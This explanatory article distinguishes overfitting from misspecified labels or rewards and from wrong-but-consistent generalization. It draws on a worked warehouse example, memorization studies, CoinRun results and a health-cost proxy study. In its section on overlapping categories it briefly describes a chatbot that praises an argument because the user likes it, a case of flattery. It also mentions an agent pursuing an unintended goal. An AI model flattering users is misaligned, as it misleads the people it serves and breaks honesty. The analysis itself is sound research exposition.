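# Telling overfitting apart from misspecified data and wrong-but-consistent generalization

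## What can go wrong between the training data and the function that was wanted?

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior depends on numerical parameters, which a computer adjusts to fit a set of training examples. The model overfits when it fits details of those examples that do not carry over to new examples from the same source. Practitioners also use "overfitting" loosely for almost any case in which a model does well in development and badly afterwards, but many of those cases have another cause. The people who labeled the examples may have labeled the wrong thing, or the examples may have fit two rules equally well and training produced the unwanted one.

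The right fix depends on the cause of the failure. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One builds a smile detector, finds that it misses women's smiles more often than men's, and improves it by adding photographs of women, which the training data had lacked. The other trains a model on human ratings of job candidates to predict their suitability, and finds that it rarely picks women. Adding more examples of women doesn't help, because the model learns from human judgments used in place of actual qualifications, and the new judgments repeat the same error. Suresh and Guttag argue that the term "biased data" covers too many problems to help people find solutions. The term "overfitting", used loosely, has the same weakness.

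### From an intention to a system in use

The *intended function* is the one the designers want. It may be a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from X-ray images to diagnoses, or a way of behaving, for a system that acts. Designers can rarely write it down. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes them as working from a loose idea of what the function should do, without an exact account of how. If they had an exact account, they could usually program the function directly.

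The designers then need a signal that a computer can score. In supervised learning, the signal is a label on each example. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and learns from the results, it is a reward, a number that goes up when things turn out well. Labels and rewards are often stand-ins for what the designers want to measure. Suresh and Guttag mention arrests as a stand-in for crime, and the pain medication a doctor prescribes as a stand-in for the patient's pain. If labels, targets or rewards systematically misrepresent what the designers want, the data are *misspecified*. Scattered labeling mistakes are noise, which is usually a milder problem because the mistakes don't all push in the same direction.

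Developers can collect only a limited number of examples. Those examples come from a particular source, such as one hospital's scanners or one year's photographs. The source's typical mix of cases is called the *training distribution*.

Training then searches a family of functions for one that scores well on the sample. In the notation of *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), f* is the intended function and f_θ is the function that a model computes with parameters θ. Training looks for a θ with a good score s(f_θ, D_train) on the training data D_train. Trouble is possible when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on D_train but give different outputs on later inputs. The training score does not determine which one is chosen. That depends partly on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters, and partly on *inductive bias*, which is whatever in the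 model and training procedure favors one fitting function over another. Such ties are normal because, as Bell and Wang point out, infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly.

Finally, the cases a model meets in deployment may differ from those in training. Any such difference is called a *distribution shift*. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) argues that the later stages of language model training inevitably leave a gap between training and deployment because they use a curated set of tasks.

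Today's general-purpose systems go through much of this chain more than once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers usually filter an immense number of examples from across the internet and pre-train a base model on them. They then refine the model on smaller, more specific datasets and with reinforcement learning, where the reward may come from human preferences or from automatic checks of mathematics and code. Each stage has its own data and its own signal. A chatbot can therefore have good pre-training text but a faulty reward, so a diagnosis has to specify which stage it concerns.

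### What a same-source test measures

The standard check is to set some examples aside at random before training and score the finished model on them. This is a *same-source test*, called a held-out or i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test in the technical literature. Careful developers set aside two portions. They use the validation data to compare versions of the model, and they use the test data once, at the end, as *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes.

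Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what the resulting number means. Suppose the test set has n examples, each with an input x and a recorded label y, and let ℓ be a measure of error, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The test gives the average error on those examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

What developers would like to know is the expected error over the whole source:

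R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

A model's measured performance is a sound estimate of its expected performance when the test data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. With 1,000 test photographs, a model whose true accuracy is 95% will score within about 1.4 points of that figure nineteen times in twenty. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, means the test data are no longer independent of the model. Repeated tuning against the same test set can have the same effect, and some researchers also call this overfitting. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) distinguishes this "test set overfitting" from ordinary overfitting. Its experiments on a standard collection of small images found lower scores on a newly gathered test set, but the evidence pointed to a small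 distribution shift and did not support overfitting through tuning.

Even a flawless same-source test checks only whether a model generalizes from a finite sample to other examples of the same kind. Y in the formula is the recorded label, including any labeling error, so the test counts a model that reproduces the error as correct. The average also covers only the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting guarantee as one about aggregate performance on future data from that distribution. A model could get every case wrong in a group that makes up 1% of the data and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. To check a required behavior that the same-source test leaves out, developers need a *stress test* designed to probe it.

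### One sorting task, five outcomes

The differences are easy to see in an invented task, where a warehouse wants software to classify photographed objects as "square" or "round". Half the objects are square and half round, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

In **Case A, the lookup table**, the model stores every training photograph with its label and answers "square" to any photograph it has not stored. It scores 100% on the training photographs and 50% on fresh ones. This is overfitting, and the same-source test exposes it. It is also *memorization*, the storing of individual training examples. If the model also had a working shape rule for unfamiliar photographs, it would score 100% on both sets, so it would still be memorizing but no longer overfitting. *SoK* (2023), a survey of machine-learning defenses and risks, uses synthetic data to illustrate all four combinations of overfitting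 and memorization, including overfitting without memorization.

**Case B, backward labels.** The labeling crew misreads an instruction and labels every large object, 20% of the total, backwards. The model learns to name the shape of small objects and to reverse the answer for large ones, which fits every label. The same crew labeled the test photographs, so the model scores 100% there too, but it gives the answer the warehouse wanted only 80% of the time. A model that had learned the intended function would score 80% on this test and look worse. Adding more photographs labeled by the same crew would not help.

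**Case C, a background that predicts better than the shape.** Now the labels are right, but the camera shows the shape correctly in only 90% of photographs, because a bad angle can make a round object look square or the reverse. The staff tend to photograph square objects on a gray bench and round ones on a blue mat, and the background matches the label 95% of the time. The two kinds of error are independent, so only the background is right in 9.5% of photographs, and only the visible shape is right in 4.5%. The background is therefore right in about 68% of the 14% of photographs where the cues disagree, and no rule using these two cues beats following the background. That rule scores 95% on the same-source test, against 90% for the shape rule. Once the warehouse places objects on backgrounds at random, the background rule falls to 50% and the shape rule stays at 90%.

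The background here is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in training but not in settings where the model must work. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure because achieving the best score on data from the training source conflicts with the wanted behavior. One would therefore expect identically trained copies to share the defect. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the warehouse's plans. If the bench and the mat will stay, the background rule is better by five points.

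**Case D. Two rules fit the data equally well, and copies of the model learn different ones.** The warehouse buys a better camera, and the staff become strict about the bench and the mat. Shape is now always visible and the background always matches the label, so both rules score 100% in training and on the same-source test. The developers train several copies that differ only in their random starting values. Some copies follow the shape and others follow the background. On photos with random backgrounds, the copies that follow shape score 100% and those that follow background score 50%.

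*Underspecification* occurs when a training procedure can return many functions that score equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one. Underspecification can be detected when models trained by the same procedure have matching scores on same-source data but perform differently on a stress test.

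**Case E: Every copy breaks the tie the same way.** The photographs are those of case D, but every copy follows the background. Each copy scores 50% when the backgrounds are random and 0% when they are reversed, with square objects on the mat and round ones on the bench. A model that had stopped working would score about 50%, whereas getting every answer wrong requires a consistent rule. This is *wrong-but-consistent generalization*, in which a model learns one coherent function that agrees with all the training data but departs from the intended function on new cases.

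| Case | Rule the model follows | Training photographs | Same-source test | Further check | Score on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Lookup table | Stored answers, "square" for anything new | 100% | 50% | None needed | – |
| B. Backward labels | Shape, reversed for large objects | 100% | 100% | Correct labels | 80% |
| C. Background predicts better | Background | 95% | 95% | Random backgrounds | 50% |
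| C. For comparison | Shape as the camera shows it | 90% | 90% | Random backgrounds | 90% |
| D. Tie, copies split | Shape, in some copies | 100% | 100% | Random backgrounds | 100% |
| D. Tie, copies split | Background, in the others | 100% | 100% | Random backgrounds | 50% |
| E. Tie, copies agree | Background, in every copy | 100% | 100% | Random / reversed backgrounds | 50% / 0% |

Real networks favor some features over others even when, as in case E, nothing in the training photographs does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that which features a model uses depends on how reliably each one indicates the label and how easily the model can extract it from the input. In case E the background and the outline are equally reliable, so ease of extraction can determine which one the model uses, and a large patch of blue is plausibly easier to extract than an outline.

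Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a similar small experiment. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those pictures: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when location no longer indicated the class, which showed that it had learned to classify by location. The network was fully connected, meaning that every pixel had its own separate connections. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut, because its inductive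 bias is different.

### Where the categories overlap

One failure can fit more than one of these names, partly because the names describe different things. Underspecification is a property of the data and training procedure together, and it can't be detected by examining a single model. A single model is enough to show wrong-but-consistent generalization, which is a property of the function the model learned. A copy from case D that follows the background is therefore an example of wrong-but-consistent generalization produced by an underspecified procedure.

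Case E is harder to classify because the data fit more than one rule, yet the procedure keeps returning the same one. D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification by the many predictors that a procedure could return, so on a strict reading case E may not qualify. Retraining can only partly settle this. If twenty retrained copies in a row follow the background, up to about one copy in seven could still follow the shape, at the usual 95% confidence level.

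A model can come to rely on a spurious feature as in case C or as in case D. Ignoring the background lowers a model's score on the same-source test by five points in case C but does not lower it in case D. The background rule in case C also disagrees with one training label in twenty, so it is not wrong-but-consistent generalization as defined above, even if the resulting behavior looks similar.

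Researchers have not agreed on what makes a feature spurious, or a "shortcut", as many of them also call it. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find three senses in use: a feature that works on same-source data but fails under distribution shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. A feature can be spurious in the causal sense but not in the other two. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which are correlated because the moon's phase drives both. A statistician would call the correlation spurious because neither causes the other, but someone predicting tides from the brightness of the night could do reasonably well. Bell and Wang surveyed the literature and concluded that machine-learning researchers mostly judge a correlation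 by its relevance to the task, by whether it holds on unseen data, by whether a human would use it, or by the harm it might do. All four criteria depend on somebody's purpose, as does the definition based on the settings where the model must work.

For systems that act, the corresponding term is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for an unintended goal. For example, a game-playing agent that had learned to collect a coin at the end of a level went to the end regardless of the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses "goal-environment ambiguity" for the underlying situation, in which two goals lead to the same behavior throughout training but different behavior outside it. In a *capability failure*, by contrast, the system can no longer do the task competently, as when grease on the warehouse camera makes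 the sorting software fail.

The distinction between the two isn't sharp. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Barzdukas and colleagues classify shortcut learning, like overfitting, as a capability failure. The classifier in case E could fit either category, because it fails at naming shapes but might quickly learn to do so from a few photographs with mixed backgrounds.

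Misspecified data and wrong generalization can also occur in the same system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that wrong training inputs may not be clearly separable from flaws that arise inside the model. One of its examples is a chatbot that praises an argument because the user likes it. Human raters may have rewarded agreement, which is a fault in the training signal, and the model may also have developed a component that infers the user's opinion and adjusts the verdict to match.

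Inconsistent use of the word "underspecified" adds to the confusion. The Google DeepMind paper uses it when several goals fit the training data, which allows goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists under-specification as a common cause of goal *misspecification*, where the training objective fails to capture what people want. Readers have to check whether the word refers to the stated objective or to the data.

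### Misspecified data and misspecified models

In statistics, "misspecified" has an older meaning that concerns the model, not the labels. A statistician fitting a model first chooses a family of candidate descriptions of the data, and *model misspecification* means that the true process behind the data lies outside that family. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) writes this as the truth p* not belonging to the hypothesis space H. If, for example, the family assumes measurement errors of one form and the real errors include far more extreme values, even an infinite amount of data will not bring the fitted model to the truth. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) still uses the term this way, for learners whose family of models is smaller than the class that contains the true process.

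A model is misspecified if its family of functions does not contain the process that produced the data, whereas data are misspecified if that process differs from what somebody wanted. In case B, the data are misspecified because the crew reversed the labels for large objects. A statistician would still call the model well specified, because its family contains the rule the crew followed, "shape, reversed for large objects". Conversely, a model can be misspecified even when the labels are perfect, for example if its family contains only rules about a photograph's average brightness and brightness does not depend on shape.

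A richer family of functions can fix a misspecified model, but misspecified data need new labels or rewards, and a richer family may make the problem worse. Suppose the developers in case B had used a family of rules too simple to account for size. The rule that best fit the crew's labels would then be to sort by shape alone. It would score 80% on the same-source test, but it would sort every object the way the warehouse wanted.

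## Has the model memorized its training examples?

Of the five outcomes in the warehouse task, only the lookup table left a difference between the score on the training photographs and the score on fresh ones. The *generalization gap* measures that difference. It is a model's error on a same-source test minus its error on the training examples:

gap(f) = R̂_test(f) − R̂_train(f)

The lookup table's gap is 50 points.

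A large gap between training and test performance indicates overfitting when both sets of data come from the same source, because almost everything else is held constant. The test photographs come from the same camera and have labels from the same crew. The only systematic difference is that training adjusted the parameters to fit the training photographs. If the model does much better on those, and the test is large enough to rule out chance, part of what it learned must be specific to them. A small gap doesn't show that the model is good, because a model that guesses at random also has a gap of about zero.

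Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, ties the gap to individual examples. Let A be a training procedure, S a training set, and S∖i the same set without its i-th example. The memorization of that example's label is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S∖i]

where h is the resulting model and the probabilities cover the randomness in training. A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because the example was in its training set. For a model trained without it, the example is simply a fresh one, so the average of this quantity over examples and over possible training sets equals the expected gap. The definition is narrower than the everyday sense of storing an example, because a stored photograph that the model would have classified correctly anyway gets a value of zero.

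### Networks can fit labels that mean nothing

The older explanation of a small gap was that the model could not memorize its training examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) summarizes the theorem behind this explanation. A family of functions has a *capacity*, which is roughly how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and the sample is large enough, training error will probably be close to expected error for every function in the family, whatever the source of the data. This guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower.

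A well-known experiment showed that this could not be why neural networks generalize. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on them without changing the settings. A network with about 1.6 million parameters fit 100% of the random labels and scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also fit 100% of the training set but scored 85.75% on the test images. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the images and the family of functions were the same. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fit 95.20% of a million random labels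 drawn from 1,000 categories.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the network with and without *regularization*, which covers techniques that discourage complicated fits, such as a penalty on large parameters. Randomly cropping the images and adding such a penalty raised test accuracy on the true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%. The gain was useful, but the network generalized fairly well without regularization.

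The theorem still holds. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a guarantee that covers every possible source of data requires low capacity, but a flexible model family may still do well on particular data without a guarantee. However, an engineer can no longer conclude from a network's size or perfect training score that it has overfit.

### Why a perfect fit can be harmless

In *benign overfitting*, a model fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still predicts well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer the term "benign interpolation", since "overfitting" already implies poor generalization. They describe one analysis of how this can happen, in which the learned function is the sum of a smooth part that predicts well and a spiky part. The spikes make the function fit the noisy training points but barely change its values elsewhere.

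In a related effect called *double descent*, test error first falls as larger models fit to the same data become able to capture real patterns, then rises as they begin to fit noise. It peaks near the size at which a model can just fit every training example. Beyond that size it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces reports of this curve back to at least 1989 and explains it with linear models. With n data points and d adjustable coefficients, there is usually one exact solution when d equals n, and the noise determines its shape. When d is larger than n, infinitely many solutions fit exactly, and the standard least-squares method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Adding more coefficients spreads the signal across them, so the noise affects each one less. Shrinking a model is therefore an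 unreliable way to fix overfitting, because it may move the model back toward the peak.

Feldman goes further and argues that on some data, a model has to memorize to be accurate. In photographs of birds, for example, a few species, angles and backgrounds are common and many are rare. Suppose a training set of n photographs contains only one of a certain kind. That kind may make up about 1/n of the source, in which case learning its label will help the model on later photographs, or it may be an outlier that will almost never recur. One photograph is not enough to tell which. An algorithm that ignores all such single examples avoids memorizing outliers, but it also fails to learn the uncommon kinds, which together make up a substantial share of a *long-tailed* distribution.

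Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes and a best achievable error of about 15%, an algorithm that does not fit these samples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. The argument also applies to a mislabeled example that is the only one of its kind, because its recorded label may still be the best available guess. Memorizing a wrong label can do harm when the example has many correctly labeled neighbors that show the label is wrong.

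The evidence from real datasets is suggestive. Feldman cites privacy-preserving training, which strictly limits the influence of any single example. On a collection of house-number photographs, a model trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained normally. But privacy methods may also reduce accuracy in other ways, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how far the results showing that memorization is necessary apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

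If Feldman is right, a gap between training and test error is not always a reason to intervene. In the worked example, an algorithm that skipped the singletons would have a smaller gap but a higher test error. To find out whether close fitting does harm, developers have to compare the test errors of models that fit the training data more and less closely.

### Soft preferences, and a dispute about simplicity

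Wilson explains all of these effects by *soft inductive biases*. A hard bias removes functions from the family. A soft bias keeps every function available but prefers some of those that fit the data over others. Wilson's running example is a polynomial with a great many terms, f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxʲ, trained to minimize

misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

The penalty grows with the power of x, so the polynomial uses high powers only where they are needed to fit the data. Training returns a line if the points lie on one, and a jagged curve through every point if they are pure noise. Like the image networks, a 150th-order polynomial with this penalty can fit both structured data and noise, but its behavior isn't mysterious.

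The formal version is a bound that has been in textbooks for years. Before seeing the data, give each function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, for error rates on n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂_train(h) + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

for every h at once. The size of the family does not appear in the formula. If functions with short descriptions get more weight, a network that fits its data well and compresses into a small file must have a low expected error. A network that has fit random labels does not compress well, and for it the bound is too loose to be of use. Wilson cites a bound of this general type that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, at 95% confidence.

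Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this leaves a gap in the explanation. The classical theorem connects generalization to the simplicity of a whole family of functions, and they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. The length of a function's description also depends on the language used to write it. Bounds like Wilson's are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen weights, which is an assumption about the data. In their view, calling this assumption Occam's razor makes it look better supported than it is.

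Wilson makes the assumption fairly openly, arguing that neural networks and real-world data both tend toward low complexity. The mathematics is hardly in dispute. The bound is useful for diagnosing a particular network because it can certify a small generalization gap once training is over. But the reply seems right that the bound does not explain why photographs of birds and trucks should allow compact descriptions.

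### An agent that learns its levels by heart

Reinforcement learning agents can also overfit. In 2018, researchers commonly tested agents in the same environments they had trained in, so they couldn't measure the gap between performance there and in new environments. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced a platform game called CoinRun to fix this. A program generates each level from a number, so the number of possible levels is practically unlimited. The agent starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right.

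Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 256 million time steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. They then tested the agents on unseen levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a three-layer network (Nature-CNN) and a deeper one (IMPALA-CNN).

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen |
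|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 points. With 16,000, the gap was 1.7 points for the smaller network and 0.3 for the deeper one. The deeper network also overfit less at every number of levels in between, which is evidence against the idea that more powerful models memorize more and generalize less. Several standard remedies also helped agents trained on only 500 levels, including a penalty on large parameters, colored rectangles that hid parts of the screen, and random interference with the agent's actions.

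The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game by the same researchers, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones. The gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

### How much do language models memorize?

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Developers usually pre-train it on so much text that it trains on most passages only once, which keeps the average gap small. But an average over a whole corpus can easily hide particular passages that the model has memorized. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that memorization varies widely by book and by model, and that two 70-billion-parameter models from Meta, Llama 3 and 3.1, appear to have memorized most of several books and all of a few.

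Reproducing a text is not proof of memorization either. A model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have stored it or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by counting bits. A model that gives a text x the probability p(x) can encode it in −log₂ p(x) bits. They compare the model under study, θ̂, with a reference model θ that stands for general knowledge of such text:

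unintended memorization of x ≈ −log₂ p_θ(x) + log₂ max{p_θ̂(x), p_θ(x)}

If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode a sentence and the model under study needs 45, the 15-bit difference counts as memorized. If the model under study needs 60 or more, no bits count as memorized. Any other information the model has about the sentence counts as generalization. The result depends on the reference model. Morris and colleagues used one trained on far more text. A weaker reference would make more of the same information look like memorization.

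"How much do language models memorize?" reports how much small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could memorize when trained on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each sequence contains 704 bits and no pattern, so anything the model knows about it must be memorized. The total amount memorized rose with the size of the dataset, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using twice as many bits to store each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits memorized per parameter.

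On real text, double descent began when the dataset outgrew this capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model has no room left to store texts separately, it has to store what they have in common. When the dataset was large and had no duplicates, the researchers could extract training passages no more often than passages the model had never seen, so the successful extractions reflected good prediction.

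Repetition probably explains much of the contrast with the memorized books. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model at about 7 terabytes. The model can store only a small part of that text, and passages that recur often are the most likely to be stored. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into training corpora at random, between 0 and 256 times. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. Models memorized the same text less strongly in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and could forget a text that did not appear again later in training.

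Random insertion also avoids the need to train many models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a measure called counterfactual memorization, which is close to Feldman's. It is the average accuracy on a text among models trained with that text, minus the average among models trained without it. Computing this takes many training runs, which is infeasible for large models. With random insertion, researchers can compare inserted and withheld texts within a single model.

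Later work casts doubt on whether the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites it alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on synthetic facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a lower bound of 2.00 bits per parameter in a small set of parameters added to an existing language model. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, for up to 40,000 passes and with carefully tuned settings, and found that the number of facts a model could store grew exponentially with its width. Their parameter count excludes the table of token vectors, which grew with the number of facts, so the result does not translate directly into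 bits per parameter for a whole model. But it suggests that earlier studies stopped training too soon to find the limit.

A model with room to memorize its training examples won't necessarily do so. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic and estimated their capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorize the whole training set but learned the general rule straight away. Larger ones memorized first and generalized later, a delay known as *grokking*. Song and Ye's explanation is that bigger models memorize faster, and past a certain size they memorize the examples before they learn the rule. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the Pythia family of language models, where larger models memorized new material faster but were slower to generalize it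 along a taxonomy. A gap measured partway through training may therefore close later.

A gap between loss on training text and loss on fresh text may also open later. Developers often refine language models on small datasets that they repeat several times, and repetition can bring back ordinary overfitting. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, studied small language models with an added lookup table for short runs of tokens. The gap jumped each time the training text started over. In one model, five passes over a small sample of further text from the original source raised the gap from 0.21 to 2.46 nats (a unit of prediction loss). With a gap of 2.46 nats, the correct next token gets, in geometric mean, about a twelfth of the probability on fresh text that it gets on the training text. Similar models without the table showed only a small gap, so the size of the effect may not carry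 over to ordinary designs.

Rare contexts caused most of the damage. This doesn't contradict Feldman, because a rare kind of bird has one correct label, while a rare phrase can continue in many ways. Each repetition raises the probability the model assigns to the few continuations in its training data and lowers the probability of the others.

### What a small gap leaves open

Training on fresh examples from the same source fixes overfitting, because details peculiar to the old examples don't help the model fit the new ones. It wouldn't fix the warehouse's other failures, because new photographs would have the same reversed labels as case B and the same telltale backgrounds as cases C to E, and the gap between training and test performance would stay at zero. Contamination can also keep the gap small, because the model may have memorized the test examples too.

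The CoinRun results have the same limitation. Trained on unlimited levels, the deeper network solved 98% of levels it had never seen, so it cannot have been relying on memorized ones. But the coin lay at the far right of every level, in both training and the test, so an agent that headed for the coin would have earned the same score as one that headed for the right-hand end.

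## Do the labels or rewards describe the wrong thing?

The model that learned the warehouse's backward labels had no generalization gap, because the same crew labeled the training and test photographs. Labels can differ from what the designers want in several ways, some far more damaging than others. Errors can be *random*, as when a tired worker sometimes clicks the wrong button, or *systematic*, as when a crew misreads its instructions. Systematic errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. Labels can also accurately record a *proxy*, a quantity used in place of the one the designers want.

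### Random errors and systematic ones

Suppose that 80% of the warehouse's photographs of a certain blurry kind show a square object and 20% show a round one. The best answer for such a photograph is "square". If a careless worker then flips 30% of all labels at random, regardless of shape, the share of these photographs labeled "square" falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. That is still a majority, so the best answer remains "square".

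The same holds in general. Let η(x) be the true probability that an object with appearance x is square, η̃(x) the probability that its recorded label is "square", and ρ the chance of a flip. Then

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − ½)

If the flip rate ρ is below 50%, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so the more likely class remains more likely after the flips. A test set from the same source, with equally noisy labels, also ranks models correctly on average, because a classifier with true error R has a measured error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R. The scores themselves are misleading, since a perfect model scores only 70% when 30% of the labels are flipped.

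Random errors still make learning harder. In the example, they shrink the majority's lead over an even split from 30 points to 12, and developers would need about nine times as many photographs to detect it with the same confidence. A flexible network may also memorize the flipped labels. If the photographs are clear and a model copies the label of the most similar stored photograph, it scores 100% in training, gets 30% of new objects wrong, and disagrees with 42% of the noisy test labels. This is ordinary overfitting, which shows up as a gap between training and test accuracy. Taking a majority vote among many similar photographs would mostly fix it.

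The result depends on flips being equally likely for both classes. If the worker mislabels 40% of square objects and no round ones, only 48% of the blurry photographs are labeled "square", so the answer that best fits the labels becomes "round". The worker mislabels square objects unpredictably, but every error changes "square" to "round".

In case B, the crew reversed only 20% of the labels, but these were all the labels of large objects, so ρ was 0 for small objects and 1 for large ones. For large objects, the factor 1 − 2ρ is −1, and the answer that best fits the labels is always the wrong shape. If a model learns the reversal for a share q of large objects, it scores 80 + 20q percent on the crew's test, but its real accuracy is 100 − 20q percent. More photographs from the same crew or a more capable network would tend to push q toward 1, so the test score would rise as the sorting got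 worse.

### Health costs in place of health needs

When a label is a proxy, there may be no labeling errors to find. Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Industry estimates suggest that such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

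The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically for the program. Doctors individually considered the other patients above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. They could therefore compare the scores with the costs the software predicted and with the health needs the program was meant to address.

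| Patients with similar risk scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the same risk score, Black and White patients have roughly the same average cost, as they should if the score predicts cost without bias. But the Black patients are sicker on average. Both results can hold because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues mention likely reasons, including difficulty reaching care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

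To estimate the effect on the program, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A test on data from the same source could not have revealed this, because it would have compared predicted costs with actual costs, and those matched. Data on more patients would have made the cost predictions more accurate, but as Obermeyer and colleagues observe, accurate cost predictions are necessarily biased as predictions of health when one group gets less care for the same illness.

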